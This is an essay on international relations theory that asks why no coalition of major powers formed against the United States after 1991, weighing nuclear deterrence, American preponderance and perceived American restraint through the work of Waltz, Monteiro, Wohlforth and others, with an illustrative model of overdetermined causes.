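# Nuclear Deterrence, American Power or American Restraint: Why No Coalition Formed Against the United States After 1991

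## The coalition that did not form

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the United States lost the only rival whose armed forces came close to matching its own. For at least the next two decades, only the United States could send large forces to any region and keep them there. Political scientists call this distribution of power unipolarity, and the leading state in it the unipole. Many of them expected it to be brief because they thought other major powers, among them China, Japan, Germany and a recovering Russia, would arm or join together until they had offset American strength, as European states had done against Napoleon and Hitler. No two major powers have since signed a treaty obliging them to fight the United States together, and scholars still disagree about why.

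### What balance-of-power theorists predict

The expectation that a coalition would form against the United States came from balance-of-power theory, a central part of the realist school of international relations. Realists start from anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states to enforce promises or rescue victims, so each state must look after itself. If one country grows much stronger than all the others, its neighbours cannot know how it will use that strength in ten or twenty years, whatever its present government promises. Realists conclude that the neighbours will respond to the strength itself, by building up their own forces or by allying with others who share their worry. Kenneth Waltz made the strongest version of this argument in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), claiming that weaker states will worry about a dominant power's future behaviour even if it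 acts with moderation and restraint. He also expected unipolarity to be short because dominant powers take on too many tasks abroad and wear themselves out.

Waltz illustrated the point with the reactions of other states to Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. In 1813 Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria fought Napoleon together, although Prussia and Austria had supplied troops for his invasion of Russia only the year before. They combined again in 1815 when he returned from exile. From 1941 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States fought Hitler together, although Stalin had signed a pact with him in 1939 and British governments had long regarded Soviet communism as a danger. In both cases, governments with little in common, some with good reason to distrust one another, joined forces against the strongest power on the continent. The alliances broke up after victory,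 as balance-of-power theorists would also expect, because the danger that had united them was gone.

These precedents fit the American case imperfectly. Napoleon and Hitler were conquering their neighbours when the coalitions formed, whereas the United States in 1991 had a great lead in power but was not attempting comparable conquests. The European wars therefore do not show whether a lead in power alone would provoke the same reaction.

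### The forecasts of 1990 to 2000

One of the best-known forecasts, John Mearsheimer's *Back to the Future* (1990), concerned only Europe. Mearsheimer asked what would follow if the Cold War ended completely, with Soviet forces leaving Eastern Europe, American and British forces leaving Germany, and both NATO and the Warsaw Pact ceasing to function as alliances. Europe would then be multipolar, with Germany, France, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps Italy as its major powers. He expected the following decades to be less violent than the years from 1900 to 1945 but substantially more prone to violence than the years since 1945. He gave no date for the change, and he thought it also quite likely that reduced American and Soviet forces would stay in place.

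Mearsheimer was less guarded in a version for a general magazine, *Why We Will Soon Miss The Cold War* (1990). He wrote that the two alliances would dissolve if the Cold War was really over, that the new Europe was certain to be multipolar, and that Germany would eventually look to nuclear weapons for its security. NATO survived, so his premise that it could not outlive its enemy was plainly wrong. American troops also stayed, and Germany built no bomb. But Mearsheimer had not predicted a coalition against the United States, and most of his forecast of war remains untested because it assumed that the Americans would leave.

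In *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993), Christopher Layne made the forecast that is easiest to check. He expected new great powers to rise and unipolarity to give way to multipolarity between 2000 and 2010. Waltz, in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), still thought the world was bipolar, though in an altered form, because Russia could take care of itself and no new great power had appeared. He nonetheless expected other powers, alone or together, to balance American power. He named Germany or a West European state, Japan, and China as candidates for great-power rank, and thought the United States would keep its economic and military lead "for some years to come".

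By 2000 Waltz was calling the system unipolar and had added Russia to the list of candidates to restore a balance, though only in the more distant future. He saw movement towards multipolarity as all but inevitable and already under way in Asia. He thought it was slow because the Cold War, unlike earlier great wars, had not left enough great powers standing to build a new balance quickly. He also conceded that theorists can predict that a balance will return but not when. An undated prediction cannot fail in any particular year, so the missing coalition counts against Waltz less heavily than against Layne. But a return of balance after half a century would also do less to confirm his prediction.

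The two men held the mainstream view. Charles Krauthammer recalled in *The Unipolar Moment Revisited* that when he first wrote of a "unipolar moment" in 1990, the conventional wisdom held that multipolarity would come next, and readers took his claim for wild optimism or American arrogance. According to Nuno Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), the prevailing belief throughout the 1990s was that American predominance could not last, until William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that it was both durable and peaceful.

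Thirteen years after his forecast, Layne (2006) wrote of his own and Waltz's predictions in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*: "Obviously, these predictions were wrong." He blamed three oversights. Realists had missed that the second-rank powers would have reasons to side with the United States as well as reasons to oppose it, that Russia, China, Germany and Japan would all have internal problems that limited what they could do, and that offsetting an established dominant power is harder than stopping a rising one. Layne still thought the underlying reasoning was correct, and he suggested that China's rise might gradually be confirming it. Peter Toft, in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, goes further and describes China and the United States as becoming the two poles of the system. If he is right, one new great power did emerge, later than Layne had predicted and without a coalition.

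### The size of the American lead

Whether a system is unipolar depends on what counts as a pole. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, follow the usual definition of a pole as a state that commands an especially large share of the world's resources and excels in every component of power, from population and territory to economic capacity, military strength and competent institutions. They distinguish unipolarity from hegemony and empire, which describe influence over others, because a state may hold most of the means of power and still fail to get its way. In 1990 Mearsheimer used a less demanding definition, counting as a pole any state with a reasonable prospect of defending itself against the strongest state by its own efforts. A Russia with thousands of nuclear weapons might meet that definition, which is close to what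 Waltz meant by altered bipolarity. To separate global reach from self-defense, it helps to define unipolarity as a distribution of power in which only one state can project sustained military force into every region, whether or not other states can defend their own territory.

By that measure the American lead was beyond dispute. According to figures from Ikenberry and colleagues, the United States spent $528.6 billion on its military in 2006, or 46 per cent of the world total. Britain came next among the major powers with $59.2 billion. China and Russia, the likeliest members of a hostile coalition, together spent about $84 billion, roughly a sixth of the American sum. The other four major powers (Britain, France, Germany and Japan) were American allies. Dollar comparisons somewhat understate China's resources, because wages and many goods cost less there. Adjusting for lower prices raises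 its share of the world economy from 5.5 to 9.7 per cent, but an adjustment of that size would not close the gap between Chinese and American military spending, which was more than ten to one. The United States was not straining to keep its lead. It spent 4.1 per cent of national income on its military in 2006, against an average of nearly 10 per cent between 1950 and 1970.

Military spending shows only part of the American advantage, because the United States stood apart in its ability to fight far from home. Monteiro counts eighteen countries with ocean-going war fleets and finds that the American fleet was larger than the other seventeen combined. Britain at the height of its naval power had aimed to equal the next two largest fleets combined. The American military owned or had access to more than 1,000 facilities in over 140 countries. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had the fifth-largest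 army in the world and more than 3,000 tanks, and American forces drove it out of Kuwait while losing 148 of their own in combat.

The American lead also had limits. Ikenberry and colleagues observe that other powers could contest American forces in or near their own territory, especially where nuclear deterrence was involved, and Monteiro grants that any nuclear-armed state might avoid defeat in a defensive war. A rival could therefore be far behind the United States in global reach and still be very dangerous to invade.

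### Balancing, and what exactly did not happen

Balancing means building arms or alliances to offset a stronger state's power, so a government that buys tanks to fight a neighbour or put down a rebellion is not balancing against the United States. External balancing relies on alliances, as in the coalition of 1813, while internal balancing relies on a country's own forces, as in the Soviet Union's arms build-up during the Cold War. Some scholars add soft balancing, in which states use diplomacy, institutions or economic measures instead of arms or alliances to frustrate a stronger state. The usual example is the refusal of France, Germany and Russia at the United Nations in 2003 to support the invasion of Iraq. Critics object that soft balancing looks much like ordinary disagreement between governments, and that a term covering both explains little.

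Layne describes two further kinds of behaviour that fall between these categories. In "economic prebalancing", a state closes the economic and technological gap first and builds up its arms later, to avoid provoking the leader too soon. He thinks China followed this course. In "leash-slipping", a state that does not fear attack, such as an American ally, builds up its forces to pursue an independent foreign policy. Both make the record harder to interpret, because a new missile or a growing shipyard may serve any of several purposes and outside observers cannot easily tell which.

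The statement that "nobody balanced against the United States" can mean three things. The first is that no hostile alliance of major powers formed, which is clearly true of the whole period since 1991. The second is that no rival built up its arms against the United States, which may be roughly true of the 1990s but fits later years badly, given the Russian and Chinese programmes that followed. The third is that no one resisted American wishes, which was never true. As early as 1999, Hubert Védrine, the foreign minister of France, an American ally, was calling for a world "of several poles, not just a single one".

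The forecasters had predicted a new distribution of power, which is different from balancing behaviour. Layne complains that his opponents confuse the two. States may try to offset a leader for years without catching up, and the world then stays unipolar even though they are balancing.

The choice among these outcomes determines what a proposed cause has to explain. Showing why China needed no ally does not explain why it bought more missiles. Anyone who claims that other governments were content with American power also has to explain why some of them obstructed it. The absence of an alliance is the best established of these facts, and the main rival explanations are attempts to account for it.

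### Which states had a secure second strike

Napoleon's enemies could protect themselves only with armies and allies. After 1945 a few states also acquired a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can retaliate with unacceptable damage even after an enemy has attacked first. Governments secure these forces by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them about on land, or building too many protected launchers for an attacker to destroy. They do not need as many weapons as their enemy. Waltz holds that countries reach nuclear parity once they have second-strike forces, however unequal their arsenals, and Mearsheimer writes that states that can assure each other's destruction can stand up to one another even if one has far more weapons.

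In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union undoubtedly had secure second-strike forces, and Russia inherited the Soviet ones. Britain and France had smaller forces that relied mainly on submarines, and both were allied to the United States. China's position was uncertain. Waltz, writing at the end of the decade, credited it with five to seven missiles that could hit almost any American target and a dozen or more that could reach the west coast. They used liquid fuel and could not move, so an attacker who found them might destroy them on the ground. Waltz thought they would still deter an attack, because no American president would risk Seattle, San Francisco and San Diego on the assumption that every missile had been counted. China therefore had a secure second strike in 1991 only if an attacker's doubt is enough and the force's survival need not be assured. Germany and Japan, both on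 Waltz's list of future great powers, had no nuclear weapons and depended on an American promise to defend them.

### Three explanations for the missing alliance

According to the nuclear explanation, which Monteiro has developed in a book, rivals did not balance against the United States because their own nuclear forces already protected their survival. A government that can deter any attacker by itself needs allies much less.

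Supporters of the preponderance explanation, chiefly Wohlforth, argue that rivals did not balance because the American lead was too large to offset without unacceptable sacrifices. On this account, even a government that feared or resented the United States had good reason not to start a contest it expected to lose.

According to the benign-intent explanation, other governments did not balance against the United States because they did not expect it to threaten their vital interests. Its supporters point to American democracy and to the benefits that other countries drew from American leadership.

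## How each of the three explanations works

### When balancing stops paying

A government uneasy about a stronger state will build a coalition against it only if it believes the coalition could succeed without excessive sacrifice. Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the American lead had made this belief unreasonable. In their book *World Out of Balance* (2008), Brooks and Wohlforth extended the argument and described a threshold in the leading state's power. Below that threshold, each gain leads other states to resist more out of fear, much as Waltz expected. Once the leading state passes it, further gains make resistance look so hopeless that it dwindles, even though the other states have more to fear. Simms's *Introduction* (2011) to a journal symposium on the book quotes their conclusion that counterbalancing had become "prohibitively costly" for the other major powers.

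To illustrate the threshold, suppose the leader has a strength of 100 and its two rivals have 60 each. If the rivals coordinate perfectly, their combined strength of 120 can contain the leader. If the leader grows to 200, they have more reason to fear it but less reason to resist, because even a perfect alliance would leave them 80 short.

Brooks and Wohlforth measure the American lead across several components of power, not by military spending alone. In their reply to critics in Simms's symposium, they argue that each component affects how much a state can do with the others, so a rival that caught up in one would still be behind. They warn in particular against relying on the size of the economy, because by that measure India would have overtaken Britain in the mid-nineteenth century, when Britain ruled most of India.

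Even a coalition whose combined resources appear sufficient has to get its members to contribute. If Russia, China and India together checked American power, all three would benefit, even one that had contributed nothing. Each therefore has a reason to leave the work to the others, which economists call free-riding. The first state to act may also have to face the leading power alone for some years. And an alliance gets less fighting power from the same money than a single state does, because its members keep separate commands and aims. Monteiro, who rejects the preponderance explanation, lists inefficiency, cost and collective action as its main components.

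Geography makes the task harder still. France, Germany and the Soviet Union, which provoked the great coalitions of the past, could march their armies into neighbouring countries. Two oceans separate the United States from the other major powers, so it is harder to attack and less able to seize its rivals' land. China, Russia and Japan are neighbours. A Chinese fleet strong enough to fight the American one would threaten Japan first, and Japan would probably arm or move closer to Washington. Campbell Craig of Cardiff University, summarising the theory for E-International Relations, says rivals who arm against the United States risk alarming nearby states and setting off a regional contest they would rather avoid.

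A government that accepts this reasoning can still dislike the United States and disobey it. Erik Voeten suggests in Simms's symposium that the impossibility of challenging American power may have encouraged Chinese leaders to concentrate on economic growth. He adds that states which cannot change the global balance are free to ignore it, and can defy Washington for ordinary reasons. In the early 1980s, with an election approaching, the West German chancellor Helmut Kohl supported the deployment of new American missiles, although a large majority of Germans wanted to postpone the deployment. Gerhard Schröder, who faced no Soviet threat, stepped up his opposition to war in Iraq in the summer of 2002 for domestic political reasons. The preponderance explanation is consistent with any number of such quarrels, as long as no state tries to overturn the distribution of power.

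The military gap was partly the rivals' own choice, which is a difficulty for this explanation. Simms notes that the European Union, China and other powers could together muster enough economic strength to balance the United States "without difficulty", yet European military spending fell after the Cold War. If countries could have narrowed the gap but chose not to, the gap cannot fully explain that choice. Brooks and Wohlforth can answer that enough combined wealth does not by itself produce a coalition, for the reasons just given. They think Russia and China would probably contend for global leadership if the attempt were not so expensive. This answer fits the 1990s best. It becomes weaker as China grows, because a state large enough to act alone does not have to worry about partners free-riding. The obstacles that remain for China are the American head start, the oceans and its anxious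 neighbours.

Another objection appears in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), where a critic grants that the United States can balance any single country more easily than that country can balance it. The critic replies that the existence of balancing tells us more about the distribution of power than its intensity does. If balancing no longer paid, China should not have been paying for it. Brooks and Wohlforth have an answer, since they interpret Chinese policy as the pursuit of growth and regional security, with no attempt to offset American power worldwide. But this narrows their explanation considerably. American preponderance would then discourage a bid for global leadership without discouraging an arms build-up near the Chinese coast. (Monteiro rejects the explanation for a different reason, a comparison with earlier challengers.)

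### What nuclear weapons add

The obstacles that Brooks and Wohlforth describe would exist even without nuclear weapons. Craig (2009), in *American Power Preponderance and the Nuclear Revolution*, thought their explanation would be much stronger if they took those weapons into account. The "nuclear revolution" is the claim that all-out war between states with secure second-strike forces has become unwinnable. Robert Jervis developed this claim most fully in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) and concluded that states with such forces ought to value stability and compromise over the harsh competition of earlier centuries.

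In the nuclear explanation, this idea accounts for the missing coalition. An ally would add little protection for a country with a secure second strike, and might drag it into a nuclear crisis over somebody else's quarrel. Nuclear weapons also make it more dangerous to challenge the leader, since a war with it could become nuclear. Craig added the fear of such a war to the preponderance explanation, in which the main drawbacks of a challenge had been the money and time it would take and the trouble it would cause with the neighbours.

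Waltz accepted the argument about deterrence and still expected other powers to restore a balance. Craig pointed to a tension between these positions, because if a modest nuclear force makes a state safe, the state has little reason to spend heavily on matching American conventional forces. But he also argued that the danger of nuclear war undermines Brooks and Wohlforth's case for keeping American preponderance indefinitely, and that the logic of the nuclear age points towards a world state. In *The normative problem of nuclear war* (2025), Craig argues that Waltz and Mearsheimer both broke their own rule against advocacy when they wrote about nuclear war, and that this threatens the logic of their theories.

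Glenn (2011), in *The Flawed Logic of a MAD Man*, replied that Waltz had not contradicted himself. (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other after any attack.) Glenn argued that Craig had treated security as only the safety of a country's territory, when governments also care about trade routes, disputed islands and the loyalties of nearby states. Nuclear threats are hard to believe in these cases because few people expect a government to risk its capital over a disputed island. States therefore still need conventional forces to pursue what Glenn calls "secondary" security issues, and still have reason to offset the conventional forces of others. Glenn expected a balance of power to return, but thought no country or coalition was yet able to restore it. His account of the missing coalition is therefore a version of the preponderance explanation.

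Craig defended his position in *Rebuttal of John Glenn's 'The flawed logic of a MAD man'* (2011). More recently he told E-International Relations that no state since 1945 has attacked a nuclear power to threaten its survival. This record supports the claim that nuclear forces protect territory, which Glenn had not denied. A better answer to Glenn is that lesser disputes can escalate, so nuclear states have reason to be careful even over islands and trade routes. But a government that is cautious about fighting can still buy ships and missiles to improve its position in a dispute, so Glenn's point holds to that extent.

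However, Glenn's argument explains an arms build-up better than an alliance. Lesser interests are mostly local and differ from one country to the next. China may want a stronger navy because of Taiwan, and Russia may want a stronger army because of its western border, but neither has much reason to promise to fight for the other's claims. A common danger to survival brought Stalin and Churchill together. If nuclear weapons removed that danger and left only local disputes, countries would probably build up their arms separately and form no coalition.

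### Monteiro's two conditions

Other scholars had connected nuclear weapons with the unequal distribution of power. Jervis asked in a 1993 article whether international primacy was still worth the effort. Daniel Deudney discussed the subject in a chapter of *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*, a 2011 book edited by Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth. Monteiro cites both as predecessors, along with Craig. Monteiro added the question of when a nuclear state would keep arming against the United States despite its nuclear protection.

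In Monteiro's account, a dominant power can try to change the status quo in each region in its own favour, defend it, or withdraw. It can also either accommodate the growth of rising economies or try to hold it back. Of the six possible combinations, he expects nuclear-armed rivals to stay passive under only one, in which the United States defends the status quo in their regions and lets their economies grow.

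Both conditions follow from his assumption that states care first about survival and then about wealth, which they need to survive in the long run. A leading state that pushes its military position forward in a rival's region threatens the rival's survival in the near future. One that severely restricts the rival's trade threatens it more slowly, since a country that falls far behind economically will eventually struggle to defend itself. Withdrawal would also end American preponderance, because without American forces in their region, other powers would arm against one another and close the gap with the United States, even if none of them intended to.

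Monteiro applied the theory mainly to China. He writes that China's economy was already larger, relative to that of the United States, than the Soviet economy had been at any point in the Cold War, yet China had remained a regional military power with a limited nuclear arsenal. He attributes this to Chinese nuclear forces combined with an American policy of accommodating Chinese growth and defending the status quo in East Asia. He thinks a unipolar world would soon have disappeared without nuclear weapons, but that they are not enough by themselves and much also depends on American restraint.

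Layne thinks these two parts of the theory contradict each other. In a 2015 discussion of the book (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3*), he argues that nuclear war would be equally ruinous whichever strategy the United States had followed. If fear of it stops rivals from challenging a restrained America, it should also stop them from challenging an aggressive one. He adds that economic strangulation is slow and may fail, so a sensible government would wait for the policy to collapse rather than risk a war. Monteiro replies that a government will run greater risks once peace no longer protects its survival. He also points out that Layne had spent his career predicting that rising powers would balance against even the most benevolent leader, and now seemed to deny that they would balance against a hostile one.

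Monteiro's argument is more convincing here, because a state can arm without going to war, and one under pressure may reasonably arm to make that pressure harder to apply. But his answer also shows that nuclear weapons give only limited protection in his own theory. They prevent conquest, but a stronger state can still damage a rival's economy or move forces closer to its borders. Against these dangers, the rival has to rely on American restraint or its own conventional forces.

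### Does survival come first?

In the same roundtable, Michael Beckley of Tufts University disputes Monteiro's premise that states seek only basic survival. He calls this a hypothesis and writes that realists have traditionally expected ambitions to grow with resources. He also argues that if deterrence makes all-out war almost impossible, a government may feel safe using conventional force for smaller gains, because it trusts that the fighting will not escalate. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. Beckley cites an assessment by Avery Goldstein that Chinese leaders appear to believe this, and that they were investing in forces for short, sharp conventional wars.

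China had plenty of reasons to want such forces. Beckley lists Taiwan's separate government, territorial disputes with half a dozen countries, the American alliances along the Chinese coast, and the narrow sea passages through which China imports vital resources. Monteiro had stressed that Chinese military spending stayed at about 2 per cent of national income for decades. Beckley replies that the economy was growing so fast that a constant share still raised the defence budget by 170 per cent over ten years. He adds that the United States pushed other great powers out of the Western Hemisphere in the late nineteenth century while spending only 1 per cent of national income on defence.

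Layne makes a related objection, that states want to survive so that they can pursue other things, among them wealth, power and status. His example is Germany before 1914, which built a large navy partly because its leaders wanted Britain to recognise it as an equal, although neither country was then threatening the other's survival. Monteiro sets aside such examples because, before the nuclear age, a contest over prestige did not carry the risk of national destruction.

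Monteiro defends the premise that states put survival first by noting that many realists share it. Waltz and Mearsheimer both assume it and reach gloomier conclusions than he does, so the premise cannot be the source of his optimism. He thinks it more interesting to show that states seeking only security may or may not compete than to assume that states want to expand and then discover that they compete. This is a fair defence of the theory as reasoning, but it does not establish that Chinese leaders were content once their survival was safe. Monteiro also concedes that a state determined to change the status quo would arm even if the United States met both of his conditions.

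The two sides also disagree about what counts as balancing. In his reply, Monteiro accepts that China was engaged in an "impressive military buildup". He argues that it served regional interests, including the ability to keep American forces at a distance, and that the United States remained the only country able to fight anywhere in the world. Even an American withdrawal from East Asia would not end unipolarity as he defines it. Beckley finds this separation between regional and global power artificial, because a China that dominated Asia could more easily send forces elsewhere. Missiles intended to keep the American navy away from Taiwan offset part of American power, so buying them counts as balancing. Monteiro's theory may still explain why China did not try to match the United States globally, but not why it armed at home as much as it did.

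Layne cites several wars as evidence that nuclear weapons give less protection than Monteiro believes. China had no nuclear weapons when it fought American forces in Korea in 1950, and neither Egypt nor Syria had any when they attacked Israel in 1973, so these cases show little about relations between two nuclear powers. The 1969 border fighting between the Soviet Union and China and the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan are more relevant because both sides had nuclear weapons. Monteiro disagrees that they refute him but leaves readers to judge. These two conflicts show that nuclear powers sometimes fight each other, but both remained limited, and neither brought any of the four states close to losing its independence. They are therefore weak evidence against the narrower claim that a nuclear state can survive without allies.

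Russia's objections to NATO expansion fit Monteiro's theory better, as he points out, because expansion changed the status quo in Russia's region in America's favour. But he expects a rival under those conditions to build up its conventional forces, not only to protest.

### Critics of the nuclear revolution

Monteiro, Craig and Jervis all assume that a secure second strike changes how governments behave. Some recent historians and political scientists doubt that it ever changed their behavior much. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), ask why nuclear powers kept racing for arms, maintaining alliances and competing for strategic territory long after they could destroy one another. Part of their answer is that a secure force is hard to build and may not stay secure. More accurate missiles and better sensors can endanger launchers that their owner believed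 were safe, so a government has to keep working to preserve its deterrent and is tempted to undermine its enemy's.

Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) supports this with the history of American policy in the later Cold War. Green finds that American leaders did not treat nuclear stalemate as permanent and sought advantages over the Soviet Union while negotiating arms control. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11* (2021), Vipin Narang called the book "a devastating strike" on both the logic and the evidence of the older theory. Mahnken and Sarkar were more measured in *Book Review Roundtable*. Sarkar thought Green had shown that the theory needs substantial updating, while Mahnken took from the book a warning that the gap between theory and practice may be very wide.

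One possible answer is that the leaders were wrong. Jervis had long argued that American nuclear strategy was illogical, because extra warheads bring no benefit once both sides can retaliate. Matthew Kroenig disagrees. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of his work, he thinks nuclear superiority gives a government an edge in crises and that academics have misunderstood the situation. But even if Jervis was right about what governments should do, his answer is of little use to the nuclear explanation. The claim that rivals did not balance because their nuclear forces made them feel safe depends on what leaders believed. If American and Soviet leaders did not feel safe with thousands of warheads, it is harder to assume that Chinese leaders felt safe with a couple of dozen missiles.

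Monteiro's conditions suggest another answer. During the Cold War each superpower tried to improve its position at the other's expense in Europe, Asia and elsewhere, and the United States restricted trade with the Soviet bloc. On his theory, nuclear states keep competing in just that situation, so the record that Green and others describe would count against Jervis more than against Monteiro. Craig resists the critics for a more practical reason. He worries that officials who accept their argument will seek nuclear superiority over Russia and especially China, which he does not believe the United States has to do.

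The critics have seriously weakened the idea that nuclear states stop competing, but they have done less to weaken the claim that such states can do without great-power allies. The large alliances that the United States and the Soviet Union kept throughout the Cold War are consistent with that claim, because a nuclear power may want allies for reasons other than its own defence. American leaders kept NATO to protect Western Europe and deny it to the Soviet Union, not because they needed Belgium or Norway to save the United States from conquest. Prussia and Austria, by contrast, needed allies for their own defence in 1813.

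### Why American power might not alarm others

Supporters of the benign-intent explanation think the argument so far has focused too much on what the United States could do and too little on what others expected it to do. The best-known version comes from Stephen Walt, who proposed in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats rather than power as such. In his theory, the threat a state poses depends on its total resources, its distance, its ability to attack and how aggressive it appears. This helps explain why Western Europe and Japan sided with the richer superpower in the Cold War. The Soviet Union was weaker overall, but its army was close to them and they believed it might attack.

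In this explanation, a government after 1991 asks whether the United States is likely to use its power against that government's vital interests. It sees a distant country that has no claims on its territory and has lived peacefully with most other rich states for decades. It concludes that the danger is small and that a coalition would cost money, spoil trade and perhaps create the hostility it was meant to prevent, so it does nothing. In *Taming American Power* (2005), Walt argued that the United States could influence this judgement. According to Layne's summary of this line of argument, Washington can calm the fears of others by restraining itself, taking account of their interests and working through international institutions.

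G. John Ikenberry mainly emphasized institutions. In *After Victory* (2001), he described a bargain in which the leading state accepts limits on how it uses its power, and weaker states in return accept an order that suits the leader's long-term interests. The limits make American decisions slower and easier to observe, and give other governments regular opportunities to object. A NATO member that dislikes an American proposal can argue against it in a council that decides by consensus, which is much easier than forming a rival alliance. On this view, weaker states have less to fear from American power because they have some influence over it.

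Brooks and Wohlforth deny that institutions limit the United States in any important way. In Simms's symposium, Voeten explains what this would mean for the bargain: if the rules do not really bind the leader, other states cannot be accepting them in order to restrain it. The Kosovo war of 1999 supports this doubt, because NATO attacked Yugoslavia without a resolution from the United Nations Security Council. Ikenberry's supporters can answer that institutions need not make abuse impossible. It may be enough if they penalize it and make it rare. This answer is reasonable for Germany or Britain, which belong to American alliances, but less convincing for China and Russia, which have seats on the Security Council but not in NATO.

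John Owen addressed the difference between these countries directly in *Transnational Liberalism and American Primacy* (2001). He argued that liberal politicians and officials in different countries tend to believe they share the same goals, and so regard American power as relatively harmless. How far a state balances against the United States should therefore depend on how liberal it is. This explains the behaviour of Western Europe and Japan well, but the absence of a Chinese-Russian alliance poorly. Owen's argument implies that illiberal governments should resist American power, and a hostile coalition would have needed their cooperation.

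The general objection to these arguments is that intentions can change, so a prudent government prepares for the next American president as well as the present one. Layne adds that American intentions were less modest than they appeared. He quotes a 1992 draft planning document from the George H. W. Bush administration, which said that the United States must deter potential competitors from "even aspiring to a larger regional or global role". The United States was also at war for fourteen of the first twenty-four years after the Cold War, by Monteiro's calculation.

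A defender of the explanation can reply that the United States fought these wars against much weaker states, and that a government in Beijing or Moscow could dislike the wars without expecting to be next. Every government also has to choose which dangers to guard against, and it would be strange to join an expensive coalition now against a policy the United States might never adopt. This reply is persuasive for countries that had fairly good relations with Washington. It is weaker for any government that thought the United States wanted to overthrow it, which is one reason the private beliefs of Chinese and Russian leaders matter so much.

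The three explanations overlap. Distance is an obstacle to balancing in the preponderance explanation and a reason not to feel threatened in Walt's theory. Ikenberry, who did much to develop the argument about institutions, also thought that nuclear weapons made American power easier for other states to accept. Layne quotes him as writing in *Liberal Leviathan* (2011) that "deterrence replaces alliance counterbalancing," because American forces could no longer be used to conquer the other great powers. Craig's argument relies on the American lead as well as the fear of nuclear war, and Monteiro's relies on American restraint as well as nuclear weapons.

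Monteiro and Walt mean different things by restraint, though. Walt's version requires the Chinese government to believe that the United States is unlikely to threaten its vital interests. Under Monteiro's, the government can thoroughly distrust American intentions, as long as China's missiles would survive an attack and the United States does not actually try to hold back China's economy or change the status quo in its region.

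## Why the same outcome fits all three explanations

When the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia and China already had nuclear weapons, the United States already had a very large military lead, and Washington was not trying to conquer any major power. No coalition formed then or later. To find out which condition mattered, a researcher would want a similar case in which one was missing. But modern history offers only one period of unipolarity, and all three conditions were present from its start. Robert Jervis observed in *Unipolarity* (2012) that scholars have neither a powerful theory of a unipolar world nor much evidence about it.

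A doctor has a similar difficulty when a patient takes three drugs at once and recovers. Perhaps only one drug worked, perhaps all three were needed together, or perhaps any one would have been enough. The last possibility is overdetermination, in which more causes are present than the outcome needs, so removing one would not change it. Overdetermination makes the obvious test unreliable. If the doctor withholds the first drug from the next patient and she recovers anyway, the drug looks useless, although it might have cured her by itself.

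### A condition for joining a coalition

A simple condition shows how the missing coalition could be overdetermined. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose that a government joins a coalition against the United States when

p × L × (1 − d) × g > c

Here p is the chance that the United States would attack one of the state's vital interests if the state had no nuclear weapons, and L is the loss the state would suffer from an attack. Defining p this way avoids counting deterrence twice. The state's nuclear force removes a share d of the danger, and a coalition would remove a share g of what remains. The burden of joining is c, which is measured in the same units as L and covers military spending, lost trade and the risk of angering Washington.

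Each explanation is mainly about one of these terms. Supporters of the nuclear explanation think d is close to 1 for the states that matter. Supporters of the benign-intent explanation think p is close to 0. Supporters of the preponderance explanation think g is small, because even a large coalition could do little to contain American power. They usually add that c is high.

Let L be 100, c be 1, p be 0.05, d be 0.9 and g be 0.1. Without nuclear weapons, the state's expected loss would be 5. Its nuclear force reduces this to 0.5, and joining a coalition would remove a tenth of that, or 0.05. Since c is twenty times this benefit, the government stays out. The table shows what happens when some of the starting values change.

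| Change from the starting values | Benefit of joining | Does a coalition form if c = 1? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | No |
| No nuclear force (d = 0) | 0.5 | No |
| More threatening United States (p = 0.5) | 0.5 | No |
| Smaller American lead (g = 0.6) | 0.3 | No |
| No nuclear force, more threatening United States | 5 | Yes |
| No nuclear force, smaller American lead | 3 | Yes |
| More threatening United States, smaller American lead | 3 | Yes |
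| All three changes | 30 | Yes |

The benefit of joining a coalition against the United States has to grow more than twentyfold before joining is worthwhile. Removing the nuclear force multiplies the benefit by ten, making the United States more threatening also multiplies it by ten, and shrinking the American lead multiplies it by six. Any two of these changes together are enough, but no single one is.

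In this example, no single cause was necessary to prevent a coalition, because none would have formed if only nuclear weapons, only American power or only American restraint had been absent. The three still mattered together, since without all of them the benefit of joining would have been thirty times the cost. No single cause was sufficient either, because a coalition would have formed if any two had been absent.

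These conclusions depend heavily on the cost of joining. If c were 0.2 instead of 1, any one of the changes would produce a coalition, so all three causes would have been necessary to prevent it. If c were 10, a coalition would form only after all three changes, so any one cause would have been enough to prevent it. Because no coalition forms at the starting values in any of these versions, the absence of one after 1991 fits both the view that nuclear weapons were indispensable and the view that American power alone would have sufficed.

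The condition also makes coalitions look easier than they are, because it leaves out free-riding.

### When one cause changes another

Multiplying the terms allows one to change while the others stay fixed, but this rarely happens in practice. American power, for example, makes a coalition less useful, but it also gives other states more to fear.

Fiammenghi, in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011), tries to account for both effects. He plots a state's security, meaning its probability of survival, against its share of the power in the system. The curve rises, falls and then rises again. At first, a state that grows stronger becomes a more attractive ally, and its enemies do not yet think it worth the trouble to combine against it. Later, its allies have all the protection they need and start to worry that it will control them. Some leave, which encourages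 its rivals and pushes neutral states to take sides. Fiammenghi calls the point where further growth starts to make the state less safe the "security threshold". Germany passed it before the First World War, and was much stronger in 1905 than in 1887 but less secure. If a state keeps growing, it may reach an "absolute security threshold", which works like Brooks and Wohlforth's threshold, and other states then come to terms with it.

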